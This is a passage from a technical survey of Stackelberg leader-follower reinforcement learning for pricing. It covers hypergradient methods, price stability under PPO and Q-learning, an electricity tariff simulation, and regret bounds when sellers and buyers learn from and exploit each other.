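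Regularisation also changes the game, including the leader's best price. In the earlier example, the buyer values a single unit at 8 and the seller's unit cost is 2, so the exact best price is 8. If the buyer instead purchases with probability 1/(1 + e^((p − 8)/β)), profit no longer drops suddenly to zero just above 8, but the best price falls to 7.60 for β = 0.1 and 6.91 for β = 0.5. A leader that learned its price against the β = 0.5 buyer would earn 4.91 instead of 6 from a real buyer who best-responds exactly.

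### A Nash or a Stackelberg point?

In He and colleagues' definition, the leader's policy is its best one against a fixed follower policy. Whether this gives a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium depends on what the follower's policy takes as input. Formally, each player's policy takes only that player's own state, but the functions that estimate long-run value also take the other side's action, so both readings are possible.

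If the buyer's policy is a single quantity, learning can settle only at the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where there is no trade. If the buyer's state includes the posted price, the policy gives a quantity for each price, q = 10 − p, and the leader's best price against it is 6, the Stackelberg price. He et al. require the follower's policy to be optimal in every state. When the state includes the price, this requirement also rules out the buyer's empty threat to refuse any price above 3.

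In a game with several rounds, even a full response schedule may not let the leader predict the follower's behavior. How much a household charges its battery tonight depends on the tariff it expects tomorrow. A leader that treats the household's schedule as fixed accounts for its response to tomorrow's price once that price is posted, but not for how expecting that price changes tonight's charging. Das and colleagues instead define the leader's problem so that the follower's whole policy changes with the leader's policy.

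An experiment by Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much this can matter. The leader earns 1 each time the follower visits a certain state. The leader then either lets the follower earn 2 or makes it lose 1. The leader prefers to impose the loss because the follower then returns sooner, but a follower that expects too many losses stops visiting. The follower sees each of the leader's actions before responding, so the partial gradient misses only the effect of the leader's policy on the follower's plans.

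The leader that used the total derivative rewarded the follower on about 53% of visits, and the follower almost always chose to visit. The leader that used the partial gradient rewarded about 40% of visits, and the follower visited only about 47% of the time. A shop that relies on customers expecting regular discounts could also make the mistake of ignoring the indirect term. It would then count the profit each discount loses today but not the discount's effect on future visits.

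### Many small followers

*Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* proves a finite-time convergence rate for a leader with a very large population of followers. Its algorithm updates the leader, a representative follower and an estimate of the population's distribution in a single loop, at different speeds. After k iterations, the smallest expected squared total gradient so far is at most of order k^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so making this bound ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations. A point where the total gradient is close to zero need not be the leader's best policy. The guarantee also requires enough entropy regularisation to make the followers' equilibrium unique, so it applies to the regularised game.

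The leader in this algorithm follows its partial gradient and treats the population's distribution as fixed. What makes this work is an assumption called *gradient alignment*. If g is the total gradient and h the partial one, there must be constants η₁ and η₂ such that, for every leader policy,

η₁ g·h ≥ |g|² and η₂ g·h ≥ |h|².

This means the two gradients always point in broadly the same direction, and each is zero only when the other is. Following h then also improves the leader's true objective. Cui and colleagues had earlier assumed that the leader's reward does not depend on the population's distribution, which would exclude most sellers. The printed theorem does not list gradient alignment among its conditions, but the paper describes it as the key assumption.

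A seller facing many copies of the buyer in the worked example would not satisfy the alignment condition. Once the buyers have responded, the partial gradient per buyer is 10 − p and the total derivative is 12 − 2p. At a price of 8 these are 2 and −4, so a leader following the partial gradient would raise its price when it should lower it. The signs are opposite at every price between 6 and 10. Alignment is more plausible when the direct effect of the leader's action on its own payoff has the same sign as the indirect effect through followers.

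The paper tests its mean-field method in three simulated economies, with 30 runs each. The leader generally converged faster than with earlier mean-field methods, including one that trains the two sides alternately. In one economy, a market where the leader steers firms toward a target level of inventory, a PPO-based method that trains all agents at once earned the leader slightly more, possibly because the paper's method assumes that inventories follow a bell curve.

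### Estimating the total derivative from data

Work on *bilevel reinforcement learning*, where one learner's problem contains another's, has recently made the total derivative much cheaper to estimate. The main idea is that an entropy-regularised follower has a softmax best response, so the leader can calculate how its probabilities will shift without inverting a matrix. In Kudo and colleagues' formula, the indirect term is the average of

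(1/β) × (benefit to the leader of the follower's action) × (gradient of the follower's value for that action),

summed over time with discounting. The benefit is how much better the action is for the leader than the follower's average behaviour, so the leader changes its policy to make helpful actions more attractive to the follower. For the buyer of a single unit, let P be the probability of a purchase. The formula then gives −(p − 2)P(1 − P)/β, which is exactly the profit the leader loses through the fall in P when it raises its price slightly.

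Kudo and colleagues also tested a task that resembles setting tolls. The follower crosses a grid of 104 cells to reach a goal, and the leader tries to steer it through a particular cell by placing penalties elsewhere. Each penalty directly reduces the leader's reward, and its benefit comes entirely through the follower's response. The partial gradient ignores that response, so a leader using it got stuck at a local optimum with no penalties and no reward. Some earlier methods that estimate the total derivative got stuck at the same point when the follower's choices were nearly deterministic, because the follower rarely tried different actions in the same cell.

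The theoretical data requirements have also fallen. To bring the average squared total gradient down to ε, methods from 2025 needed on the order of ε^(−3.5) or ε^(−3) samples. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reduced this to ε^(−2), ignoring logarithmic factors. A target ten times smaller therefore requires 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000 or more. The mean-field rate is also equivalent to ε^(−2), but under different assumptions. Saxena and colleagues allow for followers whose policies cannot represent the exact softmax response, but this introduces an error in the gradient that more data does not remove.

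*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) obtains the same order with neural-network policies and all parts learning in a single loop. Many earlier proofs assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a learner's gradient can be close to zero only near its best result. The paper gives a smooth example where this condition fails and the follower can stop at an inferior policy. Its guarantee relies on keeping the follower close to a fixed reference policy, so the leader optimises against a local, regularised response.

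Both papers are mainly about learning reward functions from human preferences. A price can play the same mathematical role because it is a parameter of the follower's reward. However, Gaur and colleagues' algorithm needs repeated fresh starts and knowledge of how the follower's reward depends on that parameter, which are easier to get in a simulator than in a market.

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, consider a leader that sees the follower's behaviour but not its reward. Estimating the reward from this behaviour can bias the total derivative, because different reward functions can explain the same choices under one leader policy but imply different responses to a new one. The leader's updates keep putting the follower in new conditions, and Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining the estimates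 from sufficiently varied conditions removes this bias if the reward is a linear function of known features. The proof assumes that the follower reaches its best response after every update.

In Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, this leader performed about as well as one that knew the follower's true reward. It sometimes did better where rewards changed very sharply, because the informed leader's gradients became extremely large and trapped it in local optima. Their method discards the directions that the data determine poorly, which also kept its gradients from exploding.

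## Why can a policy-gradient leader give stable price signals?

A policy-gradient leader changes its pricing rule in small steps, which helps the rule settle. But a settled rule can still set prices that swing from hour to hour, and a household deciding when to charge its battery needs a fairly good idea of what power will cost tonight. How steady the prices are depends on how much randomness the rule contains, how strongly followers react to prices, and whether the leader has any reason to avoid price changes.

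### Stable rules and stable prices

Suppose a seller has finished learning and charges 5 with probability 0.3, 6 with probability 0.4 and 7 with probability 0.3. Its pricing rule is fixed, but if it draws a new price every hour, the price changes by an average of 0.84 per hour. A seller that raises its price by 0.01 a day never settles on a rule, yet its customers can predict tomorrow's price almost exactly.

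*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) measures volatility by the average absolute change from one period to the next. Unlike the standard deviation, this measure depends on the order of the prices. For example, a price that alternates hourly between 5 and 7 has the same standard deviation, 1, as a price that stays at 5 for six months and then at 7 for six months. The average absolute hourly change is 2 for the first price and close to zero for the second.

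Some price movement is useful. If power costs more to generate in the evening, a flat tariff gives households no reason to shift their use to midday. A stable price signal should therefore move as much as costs and demand warrant, but not more.

### How the leader's algorithm affects stability

A Q-learning leader usually charges the price with the highest estimated value, so a small change in its estimates can cause a large change in price. Suppose the worked example has eight additional buyers who each take 4 − p units when the price is below 4. The seller then earns 16 at a price of either 6 or about 3.33, and a tiny estimation error can make a Q-learning seller switch between them. Its reward does not discourage switching because it earns the same at both prices, but the original buyer's net benefit falls from about 22 to 8 when the price goes up.

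A softmax policy changes more gradually. With a temperature of 1, a difference of 0.1 in estimated profit gives the price with the higher estimate a probability of 52.5% and the other 47.5%. If the estimates swap places, each probability moves by only 5 percentage points. However, the seller now switches prices in about half of all rounds, so the price fluctuates even when the policy barely changes.

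When prices are continuous, policy-gradient leaders often draw them from a bell curve instead and learn its mean. To get from 6 to 3.33, the mean would have to pass through 4, where profit is only 12, so a narrow curve stays near the profit peak where it started. This can trap the leader at a less profitable price, as in the earlier example with ten small buyers, but it also prevents sudden price jumps.

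Sudden switches are common in deep Q-learning, which estimates values with a neural network. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured them in two agents that learned to play Atari video games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. The rate could still be about 5% late in training, when performance had stopped improving. The paper also surveyed more than 50 practitioners, whose median estimate was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the preferred action in 10% of situations.

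Schaul and colleagues attribute the switches to noisy updates combined with a neural network, in which learning about one situation alters the estimates for all the others. When they replaced deep learning with a linear model, the switches became much rarer. A Q-learning leader that keeps its estimates in a table should therefore switch less often than one that uses a neural network. A deep Q-learning leader could also reduce switching by posting prices from a copy of its network that it refreshes only occasionally. In the Atari experiments, acting on such a copy sometimes reduced performance, because the frequent switches had been helping the agent explore.

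Policy-gradient leaders with neural networks may have a similar problem. A preliminary result from Schaul and colleagues hints at frequent changes in some agents that learn a policy directly. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training a policy network on one batch of situations can unexpectedly change its behaviour in others.

PPO slows changes to the pricing rule by clipping the probability ratio, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. If a price's probability rises by 20% per update, it takes 22 updates to go from 1% to 50%, whereas a Q-learning leader can make that price its preferred one in a single update. If prices are drawn from a normal distribution of fixed width, a sampled price one standard deviation above the mean reaches the clipping limit once the mean has risen by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the steps are smaller when the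 distribution is narrower. Clipping does not strictly limit the change, and the network's behaviour may change more in situations outside the current batch.

Entropy regularisation gives the leader a bonus for randomness, which smooths its policy and stops it from settling on one price after a few lucky rounds. But it also makes prices less steady. Suppose the seller in the original worked example can charge 5, 6 or 7, which earn 15, 16 and 15. With a bonus weight of 1, its best policy charges 6 only 58% of the time, and the price changes by an average of 0.67 per round. With a weight of 0.1, it charges 6 more than 99.9% of the time. The leader can also explore during training and then post only its average price, although this works badly if the average lies between two profit peaks.

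PPO leaders also average over many rounds before each update, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the profit from a given price varies with a standard deviation of 4, an average over 1,200 rounds has a standard error of about 0.12. A Q-learning leader that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result keeps an error of about 0.92, however long it learns. If a price of 6 earns 1 more on average than a price of 7, and this leader keeps trying both, it will still rank 7 above 6 about 22% of the time. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 fixes this by reducing the error to about 0.09.

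Finally, a leader can update slowly so that its followers have time to catch up. If each follower update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the follower's best response, 24 updates close 92% of it. If each closes only a hundredth, 24 updates close 21%, and the leader mostly observes a response to its old prices. The most direct way to get steady prices is to include a penalty for price changes in the leader's objective, as Cianchi and colleagues' grid operator does for volatile charges. Any leader can use both methods, including one that uses Q-learning.

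### The electricity tariff experiment

He and colleagues tested PPO in a simulated electricity market. They were concerned that households with solar panels and batteries buy less from the grid, which leaves poorer households to pay more of its fixed costs. The leader is a utility that tries to equalise the share of income that different households spend on electricity, and its objective does not include keeping prices steady. It sets a charge per unit, which it adds to the wholesale price, and a fixed charge for each type of customer at each location.

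The grid has three nodes, three transmission lines and four generators, two oil-burning and two solar. Each node has 3,000 ordinary households with incomes of $15,000, and some "prosumers", households that also generate and store power.

| Node | Prosumer households | Income | Battery capacity per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $25,000 | 30 kWh |
| 2 | 500 | $45,000 | 60 kWh |
| 3 | 300 | $65,000 | 100 kWh |

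At each node, an aggregator learns when to charge and discharge the prosumers' batteries. A system operator sets the wholesale price at each node to the cost of supplying one more unit there. Each day has eight three-hour steps, and random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 scale demand and solar output.

The utility and the aggregators all use PPO, with a clipping range of 0.2 and an entropy weight of 0.01. He et al. simulated 100 days with five random seeds, with the utility updating every three days and the aggregators every three hours. They specify 1,200 steps of data per PPO update, but 100 days contain only 800 steps, so the learners presumably trained on additional simulated data.

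The utility's tariffs settled during the run, with higher fixed charges for higher-income groups. The gap between prosumers and other households in the share of income spent on electricity fell from about 1 percentage point to 0.7. The aggregators learned to charge the batteries around midday, when solar power was plentiful, and sell power back in the evening. Over the last three days, the average change in the wholesale price from one step to the next was about $3 per MWh lower than in a simulation without batteries or learning.

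This does not establish that a PPO leader makes prices steadier. Volatility fell in wholesale prices, which the utility does not set. The comparison also removed the batteries and the learning together, and He and colleagues did not try any other algorithm for the leader. The per-unit charges that the utility added were also small, at a few dollars per MWh in a workshop version of the paper, compared with wholesale prices of roughly $10 to $25. In their presentation slides, He and colleagues credit renewables with making price changes less extreme.

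The batteries alone could explain the steadier prices. When both oil generators are running and no line is congested, their cost curves imply that each additional 10 MWh of demand raises the wholesale price by $2. The batteries can hold 90 MWh in total, so using them to shift some evening demand to midday would bring the evening and midday prices much closer together. A fixed charging schedule could do this without any learning.

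### Comparisons among rival sellers

More direct comparisons of algorithms come from markets where rival sellers set prices at the same time, with no leader. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated four sellers with five products each over 104 weeks, basing demand on sales data from a British gift retailer.

The study's policy-gradient method, MADDPG, learns to choose a single price change and adds random noise to explore. In MADQN, a form of deep Q-learning, each seller learns independently. QMIX combines several Q-value estimates into a joint one. The table compares markets in which all four sellers used the same type of method.

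| Sellers' method | Average weekly price change | Share of weeks with a change above 1% | Volatility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.1% | 31% | 0.024 |
| MADDPG | 1.5% | 42% | 0.052 |
| QMIX | 2.4% | 55% | 0.075 |
| MADQN | 3.6% | 76% | 0.085 |

The policy-gradient (MADDPG) sellers had steadier prices than the Q-learning sellers, but the comparison has problems. The Q-learners chose from a fixed set of price changes, while the MADDPG sellers could make changes of any size. The Q-learners also started by choosing entirely at random and reduced the probability of a random choice by only 0.5% per episode. After the experiment's 30 episodes, that probability would still have been 86%, so much of their volatility may come from this random exploration.

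Two other features make it hard to apply the results elsewhere. The reward for all three learning methods penalized price changes, so the methods might rank differently on volatility without that penalty. Demand also barely responded to price, with a 10% price increase reducing sales by about 0.7%. Some sellers therefore kept raising their prices, and the measures count this steady rise as volatility.

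*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Santha Kumari Amma, 2026) compared four methods, including MAPPO, a version of PPO for several learners, in a market with three sellers. Each simulation covered 24 monthly pricing decisions, and the study used ten random seeds. The study's "training stability" measures how much average profit varies between seeds, not how much prices change over time.

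| Method | Average profit | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| MADDPG | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Independent DDPG | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MASAC | −0.007 | 0.02 |

MASAC, which uses entropy regularisation, consistently failed to make a profit, which is why its results were by far the most consistent. Santha Kumari Amma suspects that overestimated values and sensitivity to the entropy weight caused this. Independent DDPG, in which each seller learns without information about the others, also uses policy gradients but had the least consistent profits. The paper describes price volatility under MAPPO and MADDPG only as "moderate", so it does not show whether PPO sellers set steadier prices. Steady prices would also not show whether the sellers were competing or colluding.

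An earlier paper, *Stackelberg Policy Gradient* (Vu, Alumbaugh and colleagues, 2022), compared policy-gradient leaders with simultaneous learners, but it measured how well they performed, not how steady their actions were. The leaders did better during training. When the trained agents played each other in a tournament, leaders, followers and simultaneous learners performed about equally well.

### How customers' reactions can destabilise prices

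Prices can be unstable even if the leader never changes its pricing rule. Roozbehani and colleagues analyse electricity markets in which consumers pay the changing wholesale price. The operator does not know how consumers will respond to a price, so it forecasts their demand and sets the price to the marginal cost of meeting that forecast. In the simplest case, it assumes that demand will equal the last period's, so consumers' response to one price determines the next price.

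This creates a feedback loop. A low price increases demand, which raises the next price, which reduces demand and lowers the price after that. Suppose consumers buy 10 − p units and each additional unit of forecast demand raises the price by b. Each deviation from the equilibrium price is then −b times the previous one. With an equilibrium price of 6 and a starting price of 7, prices develop as follows:

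| Period | Price with b = 0.5 | Price with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 7.44 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 6.06 | 8.07 |

Roozbehani and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which prices converge if the percentage response of demand to price is always smaller than that of supply. As demand becomes more sensitive relative to supply, prices can become more volatile and eventually unstable. Batteries and devices that automatically respond to prices are meant to help the market, but they make demand more sensitive and so could destabilise it.

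Prices became steadier with batteries in He and colleagues' experiment, but the same batteries might have made prices less steady if used differently. In that grid, a $1 increase in the wholesale price corresponds to about 5 MWh of additional supply. If the operator based each price on the previous step's demand, and aggregators bought more than 5 MWh extra for every $1 fall in price, price swings could grow. The aggregators had 90 MWh of storage, enough to react that strongly. They probably avoided these growing swings by learning a regular daily pattern instead of reacting mainly to the latest price.

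A more gradual pricing rule can also prevent the swings. In the example with b = 1.2, suppose the operator moves the price only halfway toward the new marginal cost in each period. Each deviation is then −0.1 times the previous one, so a starting price of 7 is followed by 5.9 and then 6.01. The operator does not need to learn anything to use this rule. However, prices take longer to reflect real changes in cost, such as those caused by a power station failure. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore recommend weighing volatility against efficiency and reliability when designing a pricing system.

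### Testing the leader's algorithm

To find out whether policy gradients themselves make prices steadier, researchers would need to change the leader's algorithm and keep everything else the same. They could test a PPO leader, a Q-learning leader and a fixed tariff with the same batteries and learning followers. The two learning leaders should have the same objective, available prices, amount of data and time between updates. Further tests could remove PPO's clipping, vary the entropy weight and batch size, and let the leader update as often as its followers. Running the market with and without batteries, and with and without learning followers, would separate the effects that He and colleagues' comparison combines.

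The researchers should record how much the pricing rule changes between updates and how much prices change between hours, for both the leader's tariff and the wholesale price. They should measure prices with and without exploration. They could compare the results with the best prices for a leader that knows all costs and customer responses, since even those prices would vary over the day. The test should also make customers increasingly responsive to price, because an algorithm that works well when they barely react may fail once their reactions create a strong feedback loop.

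## What can a leader and its followers gain from each other's learning?

A leader in a real market usually sees only its followers' actions, and sometimes only its own earnings. It has to use this evidence to find a good price while the followers are learning too. A seller may be able to exploit a buyer whose algorithm adapts too simply, and a buyer may be able to mislead a seller that estimates demand from past purchases.

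### The cost of learning

*Stackelberg regret* is the leader's total shortfall from its best commitment x*, to which the followers' best response is r(x*). If the leader plays x_t in round t and the followers respond with y_t, regret after T rounds is

Σ [u_L(x*, r(x*)) − u_L(x_t, y_t)], summed over the T rounds.

In the worked example, the best price of 6 earns 16 per round. A seller that charges 8 for ten rounds and then switches to 6 earns 4 less than this in each of the first ten rounds, so its regret stops growing at 40. If it stays at 8, its regret is *linear*, which means its average regret per round never shrinks. Many algorithms guarantee regret of order √T over T rounds, so their average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T.

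### Learning from behaviour alone

In Maddux and colleagues' ride-hailing model, the authority that sets charging prices sees only how far the vehicles' distribution across districts is from its target, and knows nothing about the companies' profits. Its algorithm predicts the results of untried prices from those of similar prices it has tried, with a margin of error for each prediction, and selects the prices that could plausibly turn out best. It therefore tests prices whose results are still uncertain as well as ones that have already done well.

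In a simulation with three companies and two districts, the authority wanted an even split of vehicles. Prices of 1 in the outskirts and 2 downtown gave an error of 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match. Within 25 rounds, the first five of them random, the algorithm found prices of about 1.92 and 4.99, with an error below 0.0001. The downtown price was almost at the permitted maximum of 5.

The theoretical guarantee requires far more data. It assumes that the authority's cost varies smoothly with prices, and that the companies have a single equilibrium and nearly reach it before each price change. The theorem gives regret of roughly order √T, although the paper describes this as convergence in order √T rounds. Getting within ε of the best cost takes on the order of 1/ε² price changes, and the companies need many rounds to adjust to each one. If their squared distance from equilibrium after K rounds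 is proportional to 1/K, each price has to stay fixed for about as many rounds as there are price changes.

The supplier in *No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games* has an easier task, because it knows how the retailer makes decisions. Expected demand falls linearly as the retail price rises. Neither firm knows the line's position or slope, but both see each period's demand. Errors in the estimated demand shrink like √(log t / t) after t periods, so the supplier's total regret over T periods is at most of order √(T log T). The retailer has a weaker guarantee because it sets its price with a simplified formula that ignores the risk of unsold stock, and the resulting loss can recur in every period. The supplier's guarantee assumes that the retailer maximises its immediate profit and never orders less to mislead the supplier.

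When followers have hidden types, the leader's regret can depend heavily on what it observes. In Personnat and colleagues' model, a type might be how much a buyer values the product. The leader knows what each type wants but not how common the types are. Suppose it has five actions and faces ten followers, each with three possible types and two possible actions. If it learns the followers' types after every round, its regret over T rounds is of order 2.2√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If it sees only their actions, the guarantee is of order 59,000√T. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 3.5 billion rounds.

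Actions are less informative because a buyer who accepts a price of 5 might value the product at 6 or at 9. But the gap between the two guarantees may be partly due to the algorithms. Personnat and colleagues prove the same lower bound for both cases, so a much better method for learning from actions may exist.

### When the follower is still learning

These guarantees assume that followers respond almost optimally, or at least predictably, to each price. When both sides learn from noisy payoffs, the usual benchmark can be unattainable. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two nearly identical games. Each cell below gives the leader's average payoff and then the follower's, and δ is a tiny number.

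| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 0.6, δ | 0.2, and either 0 or 2δ |
| Leader plays 2 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain payoff is 0, the follower's best response to action 1 is A, so the leader should play 1 and earn 0.6. If it is 2δ, the follower's best response to action 1 is B, so the leader should play 2, which gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. When δ is about 1/√T, the players cannot reliably tell the two games apart within T rounds.

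Playing 1 and A leaves the follower with almost nothing in the second game, where its benchmark is 0.6. With 2 and A, the leader loses 0.1 per round in the first game. If the players could not distinguish the games, their best compromise would be to play 1 and A in one round out of seven, and one of them could still lose about 0.086 per round. At least one player therefore has linear regret in the worst case. This result concerns the two players jointly, so it does not rule out a leader reaching its own benchmark.

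Donahue and colleagues propose a weaker benchmark that allows for small mistakes by the other player. Both players can then keep their regret over T rounds to order T^(2/3), and no pair of algorithms can guarantee a better rate in general. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The players can achieve the √T rate if they agree on which outcomes differ substantially, even if they disagree about which are better.

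To achieve these rates in general, the leader has to wait before drawing conclusions. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the leader's first action earns it 0.6 if the follower responds well and 0.2 otherwise, and its second earns 0.5 or 0.4 in the same two cases. While the follower is trying both responses equally often, the first action averages 0.4 and the second 0.45. A leader that commits permanently at this point chooses the second action and earns 0.5 instead of 0.6, while the follower gets 0.3 instead of 0.4. Both would have done better if the leader had discarded the early rounds.

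The leader must wait much longer if the follower gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. *Mean-based* algorithms, such as exponential weights, rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Suppose a mean-based buyer values a unit at 5, decides whether to buy before seeing the price, and has paid 4 for 1,000 rounds. If the price rises to 8, the buyer keeps buying for about 333 more rounds, until the average price reaches 5. During that time, the seller could wrongly conclude that the buyer is willing to pay 8.

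*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that a leader facing some mean-based algorithms needs exponentially many rounds to get close to its Stackelberg payoff. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) therefore looks for a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy would help the leader much. The leader, which does not know the follower's payoffs, gradually shifts the average of its past play and watches for changes in the follower's response.

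Under assumptions that rule out specially constructed games, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It still grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

### Exploiting a simple learner

A leader that already knows the payoffs can benefit from a follower's slow learning. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, such a leader can earn almost its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret follower. It cannot earn significantly more if the follower has only two actions. For example, the buyer who values a unit at 5 overpays for 333 rounds, but only until the average price reaches 5, so the seller earns no more than it would by charging 5 throughout.

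The seller can gain more when buyers' values differ. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that works as follows over 1,200 rounds. One of three mean-based buyers arrives each round. The first values the item at 0.25 and arrives half the time. The other two value it at 0.5 and 1, and each arrives a quarter of the time. Each buyer decides whether to buy before learning the price. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges 1.

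| Rounds | Price | Who buys | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 0 | All three buyers | 0 |
| 601–800 | 1 | All three buyers | 200 |
| 801–1,200 | 1 | The buyers with values of 0.5 and 1 | 200 |

The buyer with a value of 0.25 gains 0.25 on each free item and then loses 0.75 on each purchase. Its accumulated gain runs out at round 800, and it stops buying. The buyer with a value of 0.5 gains 0.5 on each free item and then loses 0.5 on each purchase, so it keeps buying until the end and finishes with a net gain of zero. It has no regret in the standard sense, because it would also have gained nothing by never buying, but it would have done much better by stopping at round 600.

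The seller earns 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. Whether the buyers lose depends on which fixed price the seller would otherwise charge. Fixed prices of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 all earn the seller 300, but leave the buyers with total net benefits of 300, 150 and 0 respectively. The changing price leaves them with 150, so they are worse off than at a fixed price of 0.25, equally well off at 0.5 and better off than at 1.

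The seller can take almost all of the buyers' value (600 in this example) by offering more bidding options and carefully timing the cheap and expensive periods. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

These schemes require buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them, but a seller can also gain from buyers who never overbid. In a second scheme from Braverman and colleagues, a bid of 0.5 always wins, while a bid of 0.25 wins only after the first third of the rounds. Winners pay their bids. The buyer with a value of 1 keeps bidding 0.5 even after 0.25 starts to win, because bidding 0.5 has the higher total payoff so far. Over 1,200 rounds the seller earns 350, again more than a fixed price would earn.

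Online advertising is the most plausible setting for this kind of exploitation, because search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on Bing whose bids were largely consistent with no-regret learning. The bids do not show that the advertisers used mean-based algorithms or that anyone exploited them.

The leader can also gain when payoffs are fixed, provided the follower has at least three actions. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the Stackelberg payoff is 0, but the leader averages about 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half. In the second half, the follower has a response that would give it a high payoff and hurt the leader, but it does not use it because the same action did so badly in the first half. A rival seller with a mean-based pricing algorithm could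 be vulnerable to similar manipulation.

Followers can protect themselves with a stronger form of learning. An algorithm has no *swap regret* if, on average, it would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot earn significantly more than its Stackelberg payoff against such a follower. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without this property, there is a game in which the leader can earn significantly more than that payoff.

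Braverman and colleagues describe a similar defence for buyers whose values vary. The buyer also compares its earnings with what it would have earned by bidding as if its value were lower. In the 1,200-round example, the buyer with a value of 0.5 would see that it would have earned more by stopping at round 800. Against buyers that learn this way, the seller's best plan is essentially to charge the best fixed price.

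When there are several followers, their learning can also hurt the leader. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret followers in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg payoff. That payoff assumes the followers reach a Nash equilibrium, but no-regret followers can settle into other patterns of play.

### Buyers who think ahead

A buyer who can refuse an offer to get a lower price later limits what a seller can gain from learning. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* calls this limit the No Learning Theorem. It applies when there is a single buyer whose value is private and never changes. The seller knows the distribution of possible values and commits to a rule that sets each price based on the buyer's past decisions. The buyer knows this rule and cares equally about all rounds. Under these conditions, no rule earns more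 on average than charging the best one-round price every time.

Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best one-round price is 96, which earns 32 on average. The table compares three pricing rules over two rounds.

| Pricing rule | Buyer | Average total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 96 in both rounds | Short-sighted or strategic | 64 |
| 96 first, then 35 after a refusal or 96 after a purchase | Short-sighted | 75.7 |
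| Same as above | Strategic | 23.3 |
| 40 first, then 35 after a refusal or 91 after a purchase | Strategic | 55.3 |

Lowering the price after a refusal works well against a short-sighted buyer. But a strategic buyer with a value of 96 refuses the first offer and gains 61 in the second round. Under the last rule, this buyer gains as much from buying in both rounds as from waiting, but the seller loses so much revenue that the fixed price still earns more.

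Learning can help the seller when its prices are restricted. When only prices of 22, 40 and 61 are available, *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* finds that the seller earns 26.2 per round with the best policy that changes over time and 23.3 with the best fixed one. Under the changing policy, the seller starts at 61 and, after a refusal, chooses randomly between 22 and 61, for an average price of 35. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 by buying twice at 61 but an average of only 61 by waiting, so it accepts the first offer. The seller still earns less than the 32 per round it could get if it could charge 96.

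A buyer can also mislead the seller by buying less instead of refusing to buy. Suppose the seller in the worked example knows that the buyer takes one unit less for each unit increase in price, but not that demand starts at 10. The seller estimates this starting point by adding the last price and the last quantity, then charges the best price for that estimate. At a price of 6, an honest buyer takes 4 units, so the seller estimates 10 and keeps the price at 6.

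If the buyer takes only 2 units, its net benefit falls from 8 to 6 in that round. But the seller's estimate then falls to 8 and the next price to 5, and at that price the buyer can take 5 units for a net benefit of 12.5. The buyer can also keep the price at 5 indefinitely by always taking 3 units, which gives it 10.5 per round instead of 8 and cuts the seller's profit from 16 to 9. The buyer has effectively become the leader, because it fixes its behaviour and the seller's price adapts. A seller that charged 6 regardless of past purchases would still earn 16.

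Economists call a related problem the *ratchet effect*. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* describes classic models in which a producer underproduces to avoid a more demanding target later. The problem arises because the leader cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

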